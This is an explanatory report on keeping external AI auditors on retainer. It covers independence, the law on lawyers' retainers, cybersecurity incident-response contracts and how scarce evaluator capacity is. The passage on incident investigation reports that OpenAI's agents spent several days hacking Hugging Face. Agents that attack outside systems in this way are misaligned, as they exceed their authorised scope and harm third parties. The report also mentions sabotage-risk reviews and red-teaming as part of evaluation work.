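# Keeping External AI Auditors on Retainer: Advance Payment, Limited Scope and Independence

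## What are external AI auditors, and what would it mean to keep one on retainer?

External AI auditors are outside organisations that test AI models or check the safety practices of the companies building them. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with outside testers for several years, mostly by choice and under private contracts. Demand will probably grow soon. In September 2026 the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump under which each company would bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether its internal controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

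A retainer is a contract under which a client pays in advance for a professional's availability, for future work, or for both. A developer could use one to be sure that an evaluator has time for it. For example, a developer might pay an evaluator in January for tests that the developer will specify in June, when its next model is nearly ready. The public would have two separate reasons to doubt the evaluator's published report. The payment might bias the evaluator's judgement, and even an honest evaluator might mislead people if the developer chose the tests and left out the ones that mattered.

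### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

How much readers have to trust the June report depends partly on what kind of work it describes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. Verification is the narrower task of confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An audit, which can draw on both, is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to provide assurance, so that other people can rely on the auditor's conclusion that the company's information is accurate or that the company meets a standard.

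The same paper uses the term red-teaming without defining it. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines it as "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities". *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two ways of doing it. An expert can take a scenario with fairly well-defined steps, such as a particular crime, and see how much the model helps with each step. Or the expert can start from an open goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. Red-teaming examines a small number of scenarios in depth, and the institute's experts usually test each one only once. It can therefore show that a vulnerability exists much more conclusively than it can show that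 none does, because the worst behaviour testers see is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible.

Suppose a developer publishes the claim "our model will not help anyone make a biological weapon". An evaluator might ask the model 500 dangerous questions and report how many it refuses. A red-teamer might spend two weeks trying to trick it into answering one of them. An auditor would try to determine whether the published claim is true. The auditor might commission both kinds of test, but would also have to read documents and talk to staff to find out whether the company tested the version it released, whether its own staff use a version without the safeguards, and what its incident records show. The auditor would then have to state a conclusion under its own name.

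Developers buy outside work for several reasons, not all of which require a trustworthy outsider. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report from the developers' own industry body, lists confirmation of safety claims, methodological independence and extra expertise as possible benefits. A developer that only wants expertise can judge the advice for itself, but confirmation is worth little unless people outside the company believe it. One company may well buy several kinds of work at once. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that, at a workshop in October 2024, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI distinguished between red-teaming that the company solicits to discover new risks, assessments by subject specialists, and independent research that the company supports.

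Calling all of this "auditing" has already caused confusion. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people took it for an auditor. In 2024 METR published a correction, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, stating that it had not intended to claim it had audited anything and describing the early work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR's staff had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what they found. Nobody had formally promised that the findings would affect release decisions. The GPT-4 testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version.

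METR's later work comes closer to an audit. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, and METR published its own assessment of that argument. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, which they regard as the peak of current practice. (Three of the paper's more than forty authors work at METR.) They also hold that full frontier AI auditing, with deep access and attention to the whole company, does not yet exist. In its early lessons, the AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe. So the June report could support only limited claims, even if the evaluator were perfectly independent.

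### Who does the work

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026, they guessed that only a few hundred people worked full-time on dedicated safety evaluation. They put METR, a nonprofit that studies autonomous capabilities and loss of control, at roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that concentrates on deception by models, at 15 to 20. Another nonprofit, SecureBio, covers biological risks. Companies such as Irregular, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test cybersecurity capabilities or try to get past models' safeguards. Governments run their own institutes, and the largest, Britain's, had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year at the time of the survey. Conventional security auditors already check developers' ordinary computer security, and accounting and law firms could enter the field. Evaluation organisations get their money from philanthropy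 and from the developers themselves.

### Independence of mind and independence in appearance

The accounting profession distinguishes two kinds of independence, and an evaluator can have either without the other. An evaluator has independence of mind if they reach conclusions without giving way to influences that compromise professional judgement. They have independence in appearance if no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt that judgement.

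METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but its independence of mind has still come under strain. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its staff wrote that their work relies on strong relationships with the companies and that this affected their decisions. They gave participating companies the option of a silent exit, set a relatively high bar for contesting the redactions that companies wanted, and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim. This is public because METR disclosed it, and the disclosure gives readers grounds for doubt that they would not find in METR's accounts.

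For the opposite failure, suppose a former employee of a developer joins an evaluation organisation while still holding shares in the developer, which are hard to sell quickly because the company is private. This person leads an examination of the developer, ignores the shares completely, and writes a harsh and accurate report. An outsider who knew about the shares would still have good reason to question the auditor's judgement, and would have the same reason if the report had been favourable. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, and would have everyone else on the team disclose any they hold. They would not exclude all shareholders, because so many of the field's experts hold such shares.

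ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026), the rulebook of a British accountancy body, requires accountants to use the "reasonable and informed third party test" when they identify and deal with threats to their principles. An older international code, IESBA's *Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2012), describes this third party as someone who weighs all the specific facts and circumstances available to the accountant at the time. Such a person would know how much the auditor was paid, on what terms, and what the auditor did to guard against pressure. That is a problem for AI evaluation, where developers and evaluators almost always negotiate their contracts privately and the public rarely sees the terms. Outsiders can't apply the test to a confidential retainer, even one that might pass easily.

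Accountants also use rules of thumb about how much of a firm's income may come from one client. A client's fees count as material when someone could reasonably see them as a threat to independence, and the usual benchmark is 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. Such limits would be hard to meet in AI. If an evaluator's only clients were the six companies that signed the White House accord, and all six paid the same, each would supply about 17% of its fees. The evaluator would need seven equal clients to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold for this reason, though an evaluator could also find other customers. The benchmark concerns how independent an evaluator appears to outsiders, so one that exceeds it may still judge honestly.

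### Money, availability and scope

A retainer can settle three things in advance: money, the evaluator's availability, and scope, meaning which systems, questions, records and period the evaluator will examine. The two sides can agree on any one of the three and leave the others for later. Here are some versions of the January contract.

| What the two sides agree in January | Money | Availability | Scope |
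|---|---|---|---|
| The developer prepays; dates and tests wait | Settled | Open | Open |
| The evaluator keeps two weeks in June free; the developer pays afterwards | Open | Settled | Open |
| Both sign a test plan for the next model; price and dates wait | Open | Open | Settled |
| The developer prepays and books June, then specifies the tests in June | Settled | Settled | Open |
| The developer prepays, books June and signs the test plan | Settled | Settled | Settled |

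All three contracts in which the developer prepays are retainers, though they are quite different. A booking or a test plan with no advance payment is not a retainer, but either could be part of one. In the bottom two rows, the developer pays the evaluator the same amount on the same day, and only the scope differs. An objection that applies to the fourth row but not the fifth must therefore be about scope rather than payment.

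Money is the easiest to separate out, because some evaluators work without it. METR has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon while taking no fees from AI companies. It does accept access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. So a developer can still have something valuable to give or withhold even when it pays no fee. Where there is a fee, Brundage and colleagues want it not to depend on the results, but they add that this is not enough, because an evaluator may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable report. A January payment meets the basic condition if the developer cannot take it back, which depends on the type of retainer. Either way, the evaluator may hope for another contract the following January.

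Keeping an evaluator available means reserving its time, and the amount reserved partly determines which tests it can run. The AI Security Institute sorted its own testing into tiers. A light, automated round takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard round, with some manual work and limited expert red-teaming, takes one to two weeks of testing. Full expert red-teaming can take several weeks. A developer that books one week in June has therefore ruled out the deepest tests, even if the contract doesn't limit the scope. The developer also has to provide a model that the evaluator can test. Evaluators have had to deal with low limits on how fast they can query a model, faults in the developer's software, and models that changed halfway through testing. If a contract commits the evaluator's staff to June but doesn't commit the developer to deliver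 a stable model by then, the staff could spend the reserved weeks waiting.

The signatories of the White House accord agreed on the auditor's scope before the other terms. In September they accepted that an auditor would assess whether their internal controls were working, but they did not set a deadline for hiring one until December. That month the White House described the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety". This is a different scope, because a company's controls can work as designed while its model misbehaves in a way that no control covers.

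Leaving scope open in January can be reasonable, because nobody knows yet what the June model will be able to do, and a test plan written six months earlier could miss its most worrying abilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run the tests, and to state what the work covers and excludes. An evaluator could do all of that in June. Who makes those decisions in June matters more than leaving them open in January. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and adjust scope as problems emerge, rather than validate an approach the company has already picked. In the case at the start of this section, the developer specifies the tests, and it would have the same power over the report even if it had paid nothing until July.

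## How does a retainer contract work?

Whether a developer can take back an advance payment depends on what the payment bought. American courts have been deciding this question for lawyers since at least 1902, and bar associations have written detailed rules about it. Those rules don't apply to AI evaluators, who can agree to almost any terms, but the rules are still a good place to start because they separate questions that commercial contracts often treat as one, such as who owns the money and who gets the unused part.

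### Three kinds of lawyer's retainer

In *Dowling v. Chicago Options Associates, Inc*, the Supreme Court of Illinois had to decide who owned the unspent part of a retainer. Brian Dowling had won judgments of about $818,000 against Chicago Options Associates and Michael Davis. Davis had paid the law firm DLA Piper a $100,000 retainer, and $87,576.53 of it was unspent when Dowling tried to collect. Dowling could take that money only if it still belonged to Davis rather than to the firm. In the court's opinion, Justice Garman (2007) distinguished three kinds of retainer.

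An availability retainer, which lawyers also call a "true", "general" or "classic" retainer, is a payment for a lawyer to be available for a certain period or matter. The lawyer earns the money when it is paid and keeps it even if the client never asks for any work. In a 1902 case, an insurance company promised its lawyers a $1,000 retainer to help it get a licence in Illinois, then dropped the plan and refused to pay. The court held that the company still owed the money.

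A security retainer works like a deposit. The client owns the money until the lawyer has done some work and uses the deposit to pay the bill. Until then, the lawyer must keep it in a trust account, separate from the firm's own money. Anything left at the end goes back to the client.

Under an advance payment retainer, the client pays now for a lawyer's commitment to do work later. The lawyer owns the money at once and puts it in the firm's own account, but must refund the unearned part if the client leaves before the work is done.

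| | Availability retainer | Security retainer | Advance payment retainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client buys | The lawyer's availability | Assurance that the lawyer will get paid | A commitment to do future work |
| Who owns the money after payment | The lawyer | The client, until the lawyer applies it to a bill | The lawyer |
| Where the lawyer keeps it | The firm's own account | A client trust account | The firm's own account |
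| When the lawyer earns it | On payment | As the work is done | As the work is done |
| What happens to it if the client needs no work | The lawyer keeps it | The client gets it back | The client gets it back |

The retainers in the last two columns differ mainly when the client or the lawyer cannot pay their debts. The client's creditors can reach a security retainer, but the lawyer's creditors cannot, and the reverse is true of an advance payment retainer. The court decided that Davis had paid an advance payment retainer, so Dowling could not take it.

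The court still wanted lawyers to use advance payment retainers "only sparingly", because a client's money is easier to lose or steal when it is mixed with the firm's. It accepted them for clients like Davis, who might not find a lawyer if creditors could seize the fee. For future cases it required a written agreement that names the type of retainer, explains why the client needs it and offers a security retainer as an alternative. If the agreement leaves the type unclear, courts must treat it as a security retainer. These standards did not apply to DLA Piper's letter, which predated them. Three of the seven justices thought the letter too ambiguous to interpret without more evidence and would have sent that part of the case back to the trial court.

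The choice of account could matter more for an AI evaluator than for a law firm. Suppose a small nonprofit takes $600,000 in January for tests in June. If the money stays in a separate account until June, the developer is protected if the nonprofit fails, but the nonprofit can't use the money to hire staff to run the tests. If the nonprofit owns the money immediately, it can hire them, but by June there may be nothing left to refund.

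### When has a lawyer earned the money?

The American Bar Association is stricter than Illinois about prepaid fees. States adopt its Model Rules of Professional Conduct with their own changes, and its ethics committee explained how the rules apply to prepaid fees in Formal Opinion 505 of May 2023. *Proposed Amendment of MRPC 1.15* (Sitto, 2023), a Michigan lawyer's letter about that state's rules, includes the full opinion. Under Model Rule 1.15(c), lawyers must put any fee for future work into a trust account and may withdraw it only as they earn it. This would rule out Illinois's advance payment retainer.

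The committee acknowledged that a considerable minority of American jurisdictions let lawyers own prepaid fees immediately, usually with a duty to refund them if the work isn't done. It illustrated the danger with an Oregon case in which a lawyer with pressing debts spent clients' fees before doing the work, as the state's rules allowed. The lawyer then could not pay the refunds clients were owed, and some of them had to go without a lawyer.

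Under Model Rule 1.16(d), a lawyer whose client leaves must refund any advance payment that the lawyer has not earned. The committee gave the example of a woman who pays a divorce lawyer a "nonrefundable retainer" of $6,000, which covers 20 hours at $300 an hour. Three weeks later she decides to reconcile with her husband. The lawyer has worked 5.5 hours, worth $1,650, and spent $150 on a filing fee. According to the committee, the lawyer owes her the remaining $4,200, whatever the agreement says about refunds.

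The committee then considered the same facts with different wording, calling the $6,000 an "engagement fee" that assures the lawyer's availability and is "earned upon receipt". The lawyer still owes her $4,200, because the lawyer planned to bill hours against the money, which made it a prepayment for work even though it was called an availability fee.

A genuine availability fee works like an option contract. The client pays for the right to call on the lawyer later, and the lawyer charges separately for any work. The lawyer may still have to return the fee. For example, if a company pays a lawyer to be on call for a hostile takeover bid, and the lawyer declines the job when the bid arrives, the company may be able to recover the fee. By custom the lawyer has earned it, but the lawyer never provided the availability. To keep the fee, a lawyer must also be able to show that the client got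 something valuable or that the lawyer gave something up, such as other work. Being willing to do the job isn't enough, because every lawyer who accepts a case promises that.

Lawyers sometimes charge a single fee for both availability and work. The committee expected courts to treat such a fee as refundable unless the lawyer had earned it by working. An AI developer might similarly prepay an evaluator for two weeks in June and plan to specify the tests later, with a single price covering both the reservation and some testing. If the developer cancels in May, the evaluator may have turned away another client for those weeks, but it would struggle to keep the money under the approach the committee expected. Charging separately for the reservation would make the evaluator's claim much stronger.

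Lawyers can also agree a fixed fee for a whole job and earn part of it at each milestone. The committee accepted this as long as lawyers don't earn an unreasonable share of the fee at the early milestones. It also considered a company that pays a lawyer every month, under a renewable one-year contract, to handle all its debt collections. The committee saw this as a fixed fee for several jobs, although people often call it a retainer. A developer that releases several models a year and pays one evaluator to test each of them would have a similar arrangement.

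### Why clients can leave

The refund rule has a purpose beyond protecting people's savings. The New York lawyer Edward Cooperman tested the rule by charging three clients minimum fees of $15,000, $5,000 and $10,000 and telling them in writing that the fees were nonrefundable. All three fired him, one of them two days after signing. He refused to refund any of the money, although the local grievance committee had sent him two formal letters of caution. A court suspended him from practice for two years.

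New York's highest court upheld the suspension in *Matter of Cooperman* (Bellacosa, 1994). It held that clients have an absolute right to dismiss their lawyer, with or without a reason, and that clients who stand to lose the entire fee can't use that right freely, which would leave them in "hostage status". Cooperman had acknowledged that the clause was mainly meant to stop clients from firing him. He argued that only an excessive fee should count as a violation, but the court disagreed, because even a reasonable fee can trap a client if leaving means losing it.

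Under the ruling, fired lawyers can still recover the fair value of the work they have done. Availability retainers also remained valid, and some lawyers have since defended "non-refundable" fees on that basis. In a later case, *Matter of Tate*, a disciplinary panel accepted that a fee with this label was really a payment for availability, which the lawyer had earned on receipt, according to the New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Non-Refundable Fees*. A fee's validity therefore depends on whether it paid for availability or future work, not on whether it was called "non-refundable".

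### Limited scope and other people's money

Model Rule 1.2(c) lets a lawyer limit the scope of the work if the limit is reasonable in the circumstances and the client gives informed consent. The rule applies regardless of when or whether the client pays. In the official comment's example, a client with a common and fairly simple legal problem might agree to a short telephone call, but that limit would be unreasonable if the call were too short to produce advice the client could rely on. The lawyer must also do the limited work competently.

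Suppose a shop owner asks a lawyer to read only the rent clause of a lease. The lawyer should explain that other clauses could cause trouble, and the owner can then decide whether to take the risk. Consent is a fairly good safeguard here because the person who agrees to the limited review is also the one who loses money if, say, the repair clause turns out to be ruinous.

Model Rule 1.8(f) covers lawyers who are paid by someone other than the client, such as a parent paying for an adult son's criminal defence. The son must give informed consent, the parent must not interfere with the lawyer's independent judgement or relationship with the son, and the lawyer must protect the son's confidential information, even from the parent. According to the official comments, people who pay for someone else's lawyer often want to keep the cost down and find out how the case is going. The rule allows the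 payment but relies on the lawyer to ignore the payer's wishes. This report later considers how well auditors do that.

### Cybersecurity retainers

Companies under attack from hackers need investigators within hours, and negotiating a contract can take longer. Many therefore sign one in advance, usually called an "incident response retainer", with a cybersecurity company. These contracts are probably the closest commercial model for a retained AI evaluator, because in both cases the client wants scarce specialists at short notice for technical work it can't specify in advance.

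Sellers of incident response services also use the word "retainer" loosely. *Incident Response Retainer* (2021), from the security company Mandiant, describes two versions. The "no-cost retainer" was really an agreement on hourly rates and legal terms, since the client paid nothing until it declared an incident. In the other version, the client bought a block of hours in advance at a discount. Clients could add a guarantee that someone would contact them within four hours of an alert, or within two hours under the enhanced guarantee.

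Larger blocks usually cost less per hour. GuidePoint Security (2021) sold 40 hours at $400 each, 80 hours at $375 or 200 hours at $350, for totals of $16,000, $30,000 or $70,000. All three came with the same deadlines of four hours for a first response, eight for remote investigation and 48 for investigators on site. Palo Alto Networks instead guarantees faster responses to clients who buy more. Those with 250 prepaid credits get a remote response within 24 hours, and those with 550 get one within eight. A rate of $400 an hour is fairly ordinary for this work. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *Price List 8010B Cybersecurity Professional Services* caps what suppliers may charge the state's public bodies for incident response at $144 to $270 an hour for one company, about $420 to $439 for another and $485 to $540 for Accenture.

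Governments also buy incident-response retainers. In one British public-sector agreement, Contracts Finder's *G-Cloud 12 Call-Off Contract*, the buyer reserves a set number of hours for incidents it can't handle alone and may spend unused hours on "Linked Services". In a tender on BidNet Direct, an American state asks bidders to commit to responding to critical incidents within four hours and to others within eight.

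#### One contract in detail

NCC Group, a British security company, sets out its standard retainer terms in *Retained Incident Response Services* (2024). The client pays an annual retainer fee and a fee for a minimum number of hours when it signs. NCC has no obligations until it has received both. The contract renews every year unless one side gives at least 30 days' notice.

When the client reports an incident, NCC promises to telephone within one, three or six hours, depending on the level of service. It reviews the initial information and writes a proposal that sets out the scope of the work. The client agrees to supply information promptly and to make available at least one employee who knows the affected systems well. Like an AI evaluator prepaid in January, NCC has its money before anyone knows the scope, but NCC rather than the client drafts the scope, after seeing the problem.

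NCC does not guarantee its deadlines if one event hits most of its incident-response clients at the same time. This is understandable, because it would otherwise have to employ enough people for its busiest day of the year. But the reservation may fail when clients need it most. An evaluator with several AI developers on retainer would have the same problem if they all finished new models in the same month.

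Both of NCC's fees are "non-refundable in all circumstances", even if the contract ends early. A New York lawyer who charged for hours on these terms would be committing the same offence as Cooperman. But a security company's business clients don't have the special right to leave that a lawyer's clients have, and they can compare suppliers before they sign.

The client can exchange each leftover hour for an hour of another service, such as security testing or training, regardless of NCC's usual price for it. The two sides must schedule the work to take place within a month of the end of the contract year, unless they agree otherwise. If the client then cancels or moves the date, it loses the hours.

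NCC also charges for late cancellations, because it assigns its staff weeks in advance. A client that cancels or postpones within seven days of the start date owes the full price of the scheduled days, or half if it does so eight to 14 days before. NCC reduces the charge if it finds other work for the staff. This is a much narrower claim than keeping the whole prepayment, because the charge is meant to reflect what the cancellation cost NCC. It resembles the proof that the American Bar Association's committee wanted from lawyers who charge for availability.

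#### Hours that expire, roll over or change into something else

Other suppliers put tighter limits on leftover hours. In Trustwave's *Incident Response Retainer* (2024), a client buys 40, 80 or 160 hours for the year, and an investigator responds to any incident within an hour. After the first three months, the client can also use hours for preventive work, including training, reviews of its emergency plans, penetration testing and red-teaming. It must give written notice at least three months before the year ends, so it can't save all its hours for emergencies until the last few weeks and then switch the unused ones to preventive work.

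Clients with the larger blocks can carry over up to 40 unused hours if they buy another year, but they must use them for preventive work within three months. Redscan's *Incident Response Retainer Service* lets clients keep 20% of unused credits when they renew. On these terms, rollover, which is sometimes sold as flexibility, also gives clients a reason to stay with the same supplier.

The European Union is building a public version of the retainer contract. *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes a pool of private security companies on standby to help member states and EU institutions that suffer major attacks. The scheme is part of a funding programme that allocates €36 million to improving cyber threat response and reporting. If no attack requires the reserved services, the contracts may allow them to be used for preparedness work instead.

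The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act requires companies bidding for the work to state their conversion terms in the tender and prove that their governing structure is unlikely to compromise their impartiality. When several requests arrive at once, the situation in which NCC's guarantee lapses, officials rank them by criteria such as the severity of the incident and the kind of organisation affected. The victim doesn't choose the supplier's priorities, because the victim isn't paying. Within two months of the end of the support, the victim's government or institution must also report on the service and its results to the European Commission and ENISA, among others, whereas an ordinary commercial client can keep the matter private.

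### The same 1,500 hours under three contracts

Suppose an AI developer expects to need 1,500 hours of outside testing this year at $400 an hour, but uses only 900. Here is what it would pay under three different contracts.

| Contract | Paid in January | Paid later | Refund | Total cost | Cost per hour used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance fee, with a refund for unused hours | $600,000 | $0 | $240,000 | $360,000 | $400 |
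| Block of hours that expires at the end of the year | $600,000 | $0 | $0 | $600,000 | $667 |
| Availability fee, with hourly billing for the work | $100,000 | $360,000 | $0 | $460,000 | $511 |

For the same 900 hours of work, the evaluator receives between $360,000 and $600,000, depending on the contract. The advance fee is always cheapest for the developer, because the developer pays only for work. The availability fee is cheaper than the expiring block if the developer uses fewer than 1,250 hours, and more expensive if it uses more. At 1,250 hours, the $100,000 fee plus $400 an hour comes to $600,000, the same as the block.

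If the developer cancels its model and uses no hours, the evaluator keeps $600,000 from the expiring block, $100,000 from the availability fee and nothing from the advance fee. An evaluator that wants to hire permanent staff would worry about this case. The advance fee puts a lot of money in its account in January, but it can't safely spend it until it has done the work. The availability fee is much smaller, but the evaluator can spend all of it.

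Conversion and rollover would change the result for the expiring block. On NCC's terms, the developer could exchange all 600 leftover hours for other services. That's 75 eight-hour days of work in about a month, so the evaluator would need nearly four people working full-time. With Trustwave's limit of 40 hours, the developer would keep $16,000 worth of work and lose $224,000 worth. With Redscan's 20% limit, it would keep 120 hours, worth $48,000. The evaluator keeps the money in every case, but the leftover hours may not produce any more evidence about the model, because the developer could use them for staff training.

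The contracts also differ in what an extra hour of testing costs. A developer that has bought the expiring block pays nothing extra for hours 901 to 1,500, so it may as well ask for more tests. Each extra hour reduces the developer's refund by $400 under the advance fee and adds $400 to its bill under the availability fee.

Now suppose the developer did plan to use all 1,500 hours, but after 900 hours the evaluator has found something embarrassing and the developer wants to stop. With the advance fee, it can end the contract and get $240,000 back. With the availability fee, it can stop asking for work and avoid $240,000 of further bills. With the expiring block, it saves nothing by stopping. The expiring block is therefore the only one of the three contracts that gives the developer no financial reason to end the examination early, although a New York court would not let a lawyer use it.

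### Loyalty to a client and duty to outsiders

The rules for lawyers' retainers have the wrong effect when applied to auditors, because lawyers and auditors serve different people. Bellacosa wrote that a lawyer owes the client "undivided loyalty" and must put the client's interests above the lawyer's own. Since the lawyer is there only to help the client, a client who loses trust in the lawyer should be able to leave and take back the unspent money. An auditor's report is for people who did not hire the auditor and often can't see the contract. If the audited company can leave freely, those people may lose the report they needed.

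The United States Supreme Court drew this contrast in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* in 1984. The tax authorities wanted an accounting firm's working papers on a client, and a lower court had given the papers protection similar to that for lawyers' working papers. The Supreme Court rejected that protection. It reasoned that a lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and advocate, whereas an auditor who certifies a company's public accounts acts as a "public watchdog" and owes ultimate allegiance to the company's creditors, its shareholders and the investing public. No court has held that AI evaluators have such a duty, but a developer that publishes an evaluator's report to reassure the public is asking people to trust the evaluator as if it did.

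Informed consent also does much less to justify a limited scope in an AI audit. A shop owner who has a lawyer read only one clause of a lease risks their own money, but a developer that has an auditor test one model and skip another mostly risks other people's safety. Even if the developer fully understands the limit and agrees to it in writing, its consent does not protect readers of the report.

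A closer comparison is a parent who pays for a son's lawyer, with the developer as the parent and the public as the son. But unlike the son, the public can't meet the auditor and give informed consent. Confidentiality is also reversed, because the son's lawyer keeps the son's secrets from the parent, while an AI auditor usually promises to keep the developer's secrets from the public.

Incident-response companies are closer to lawyers in this respect, because they investigate for the client and send the client their report. NCC's contract makes one small exception, for cases where its investigators find a critical flaw in another company's software. NCC may then warn that company to protect other users, provided that it doesn't identify the client or break its promises of confidentiality. An AI auditor would need much wider permission, because its readers have to know which developer the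 findings are about.

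## Is evaluator capacity scarce enough to be worth reserving?

Reserving an evaluator's time is worth paying for only if the evaluator might otherwise be busy. AI evaluators probably are too busy to take on more work in some months, because few people can do the most demanding work and several developers may want it at once. It's less clear that staff time is the scarcest resource. Evaluators are also short of access to models, computing power and reliable methods, and reserving their time doesn't provide any of these.

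### What developers have to do

The nearest deadline comes from the White House accord. The September text covered internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it set no dates. On 3 December the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire the external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

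These voluntary pledges set no date for the auditor's work. As The Jerusalem Post reports them, the dated commitments also don't specify who counts as an auditor, what the auditor may see or whether anyone will publish the results. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a retainer that leaves the scope open, even if the auditor examined nothing before the board committee met.

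At least two of the six companies had evaluators before the deadline existed. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November and presented them as meeting its commitments under the accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, with several others in early discussions. METR, a small nonprofit, is also on OpenAI's list, so two of the six companies already share it.

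The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more demanding. The European Commission published it in July 2025, and developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". A developer that signs the chapter must test such a model itself and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security.

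There are two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it has tried and failed to find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. If it still can't appoint one, it may go ahead, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. (A company with no auditor on 3 December could not have completed a call of that length before the accord's deadline, because only 19 business days remained.)

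Under this rule, a developer that would rather avoid outside tests loses little if every good evaluator is busy, because it can use the shortage as an excuse. A developer that reserves an evaluator gives up that excuse, but it also leaves fewer evaluators for competitors, which may make the excuse easier for them to use.

American state laws add less demand. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Neither law, as enacted, requires an outside audit. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required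 annual third-party audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

Investigating incidents is the evaluator work that most closely matches a cybersecurity retainer, because nobody can schedule it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's account, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to understand what the agents had done. OpenAI has since proposed a public incident-reporting system in which third-party auditors would handle the more complex cases.

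### Who could do it

Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement written on METR's behalf that describes the organisation as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. METR raises money from donors, so it has an interest in saying this, but its size makes the complaint believable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has brought in six METR employees and given them equipment and workspace. If METR still had the 21 to 50 staff that Brundage and colleagues estimated in January, those six would be between 12% and 29% of the organisation. Placing six people at each of the six accord companies would take 36.

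METR has probably grown since January, because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, according to its *Updates* page. Governments also want its time. It gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for these models, and works with Britain's AI Security Institute.

The British institute is much bigger than METR, but it assessed only 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the defence think tank RUSI. That averages one every three and a half weeks. The institute was new for part of that period and also does research, so it could probably assess more models now if testing were its only job.

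The number of people an audit needs depends on its scope. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every job on the development side. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors can't examine the work of a role their own team lacks. By that standard, six people could not audit a large developer. But the standard seems too strict for narrower audits. Someone checking whether a company tested the model it released doesn't need to know how to design chips or clean training data.

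Large consultancies could add many more people, and they can hire faster than a nonprofit can. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that many existing evaluations concentrate on performance and miss things like how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. So far more people can run some kind of test than can judge whether a model is hiding its intentions.

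Politics may further reduce the supply of usable evaluators. Curi also found that some White House officials and AI executives consider the established evaluators too close to the top developers. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models instead, which would address the staffing problem but expose every developer's secrets to its competitors.

#### People a developer can trust with its secrets

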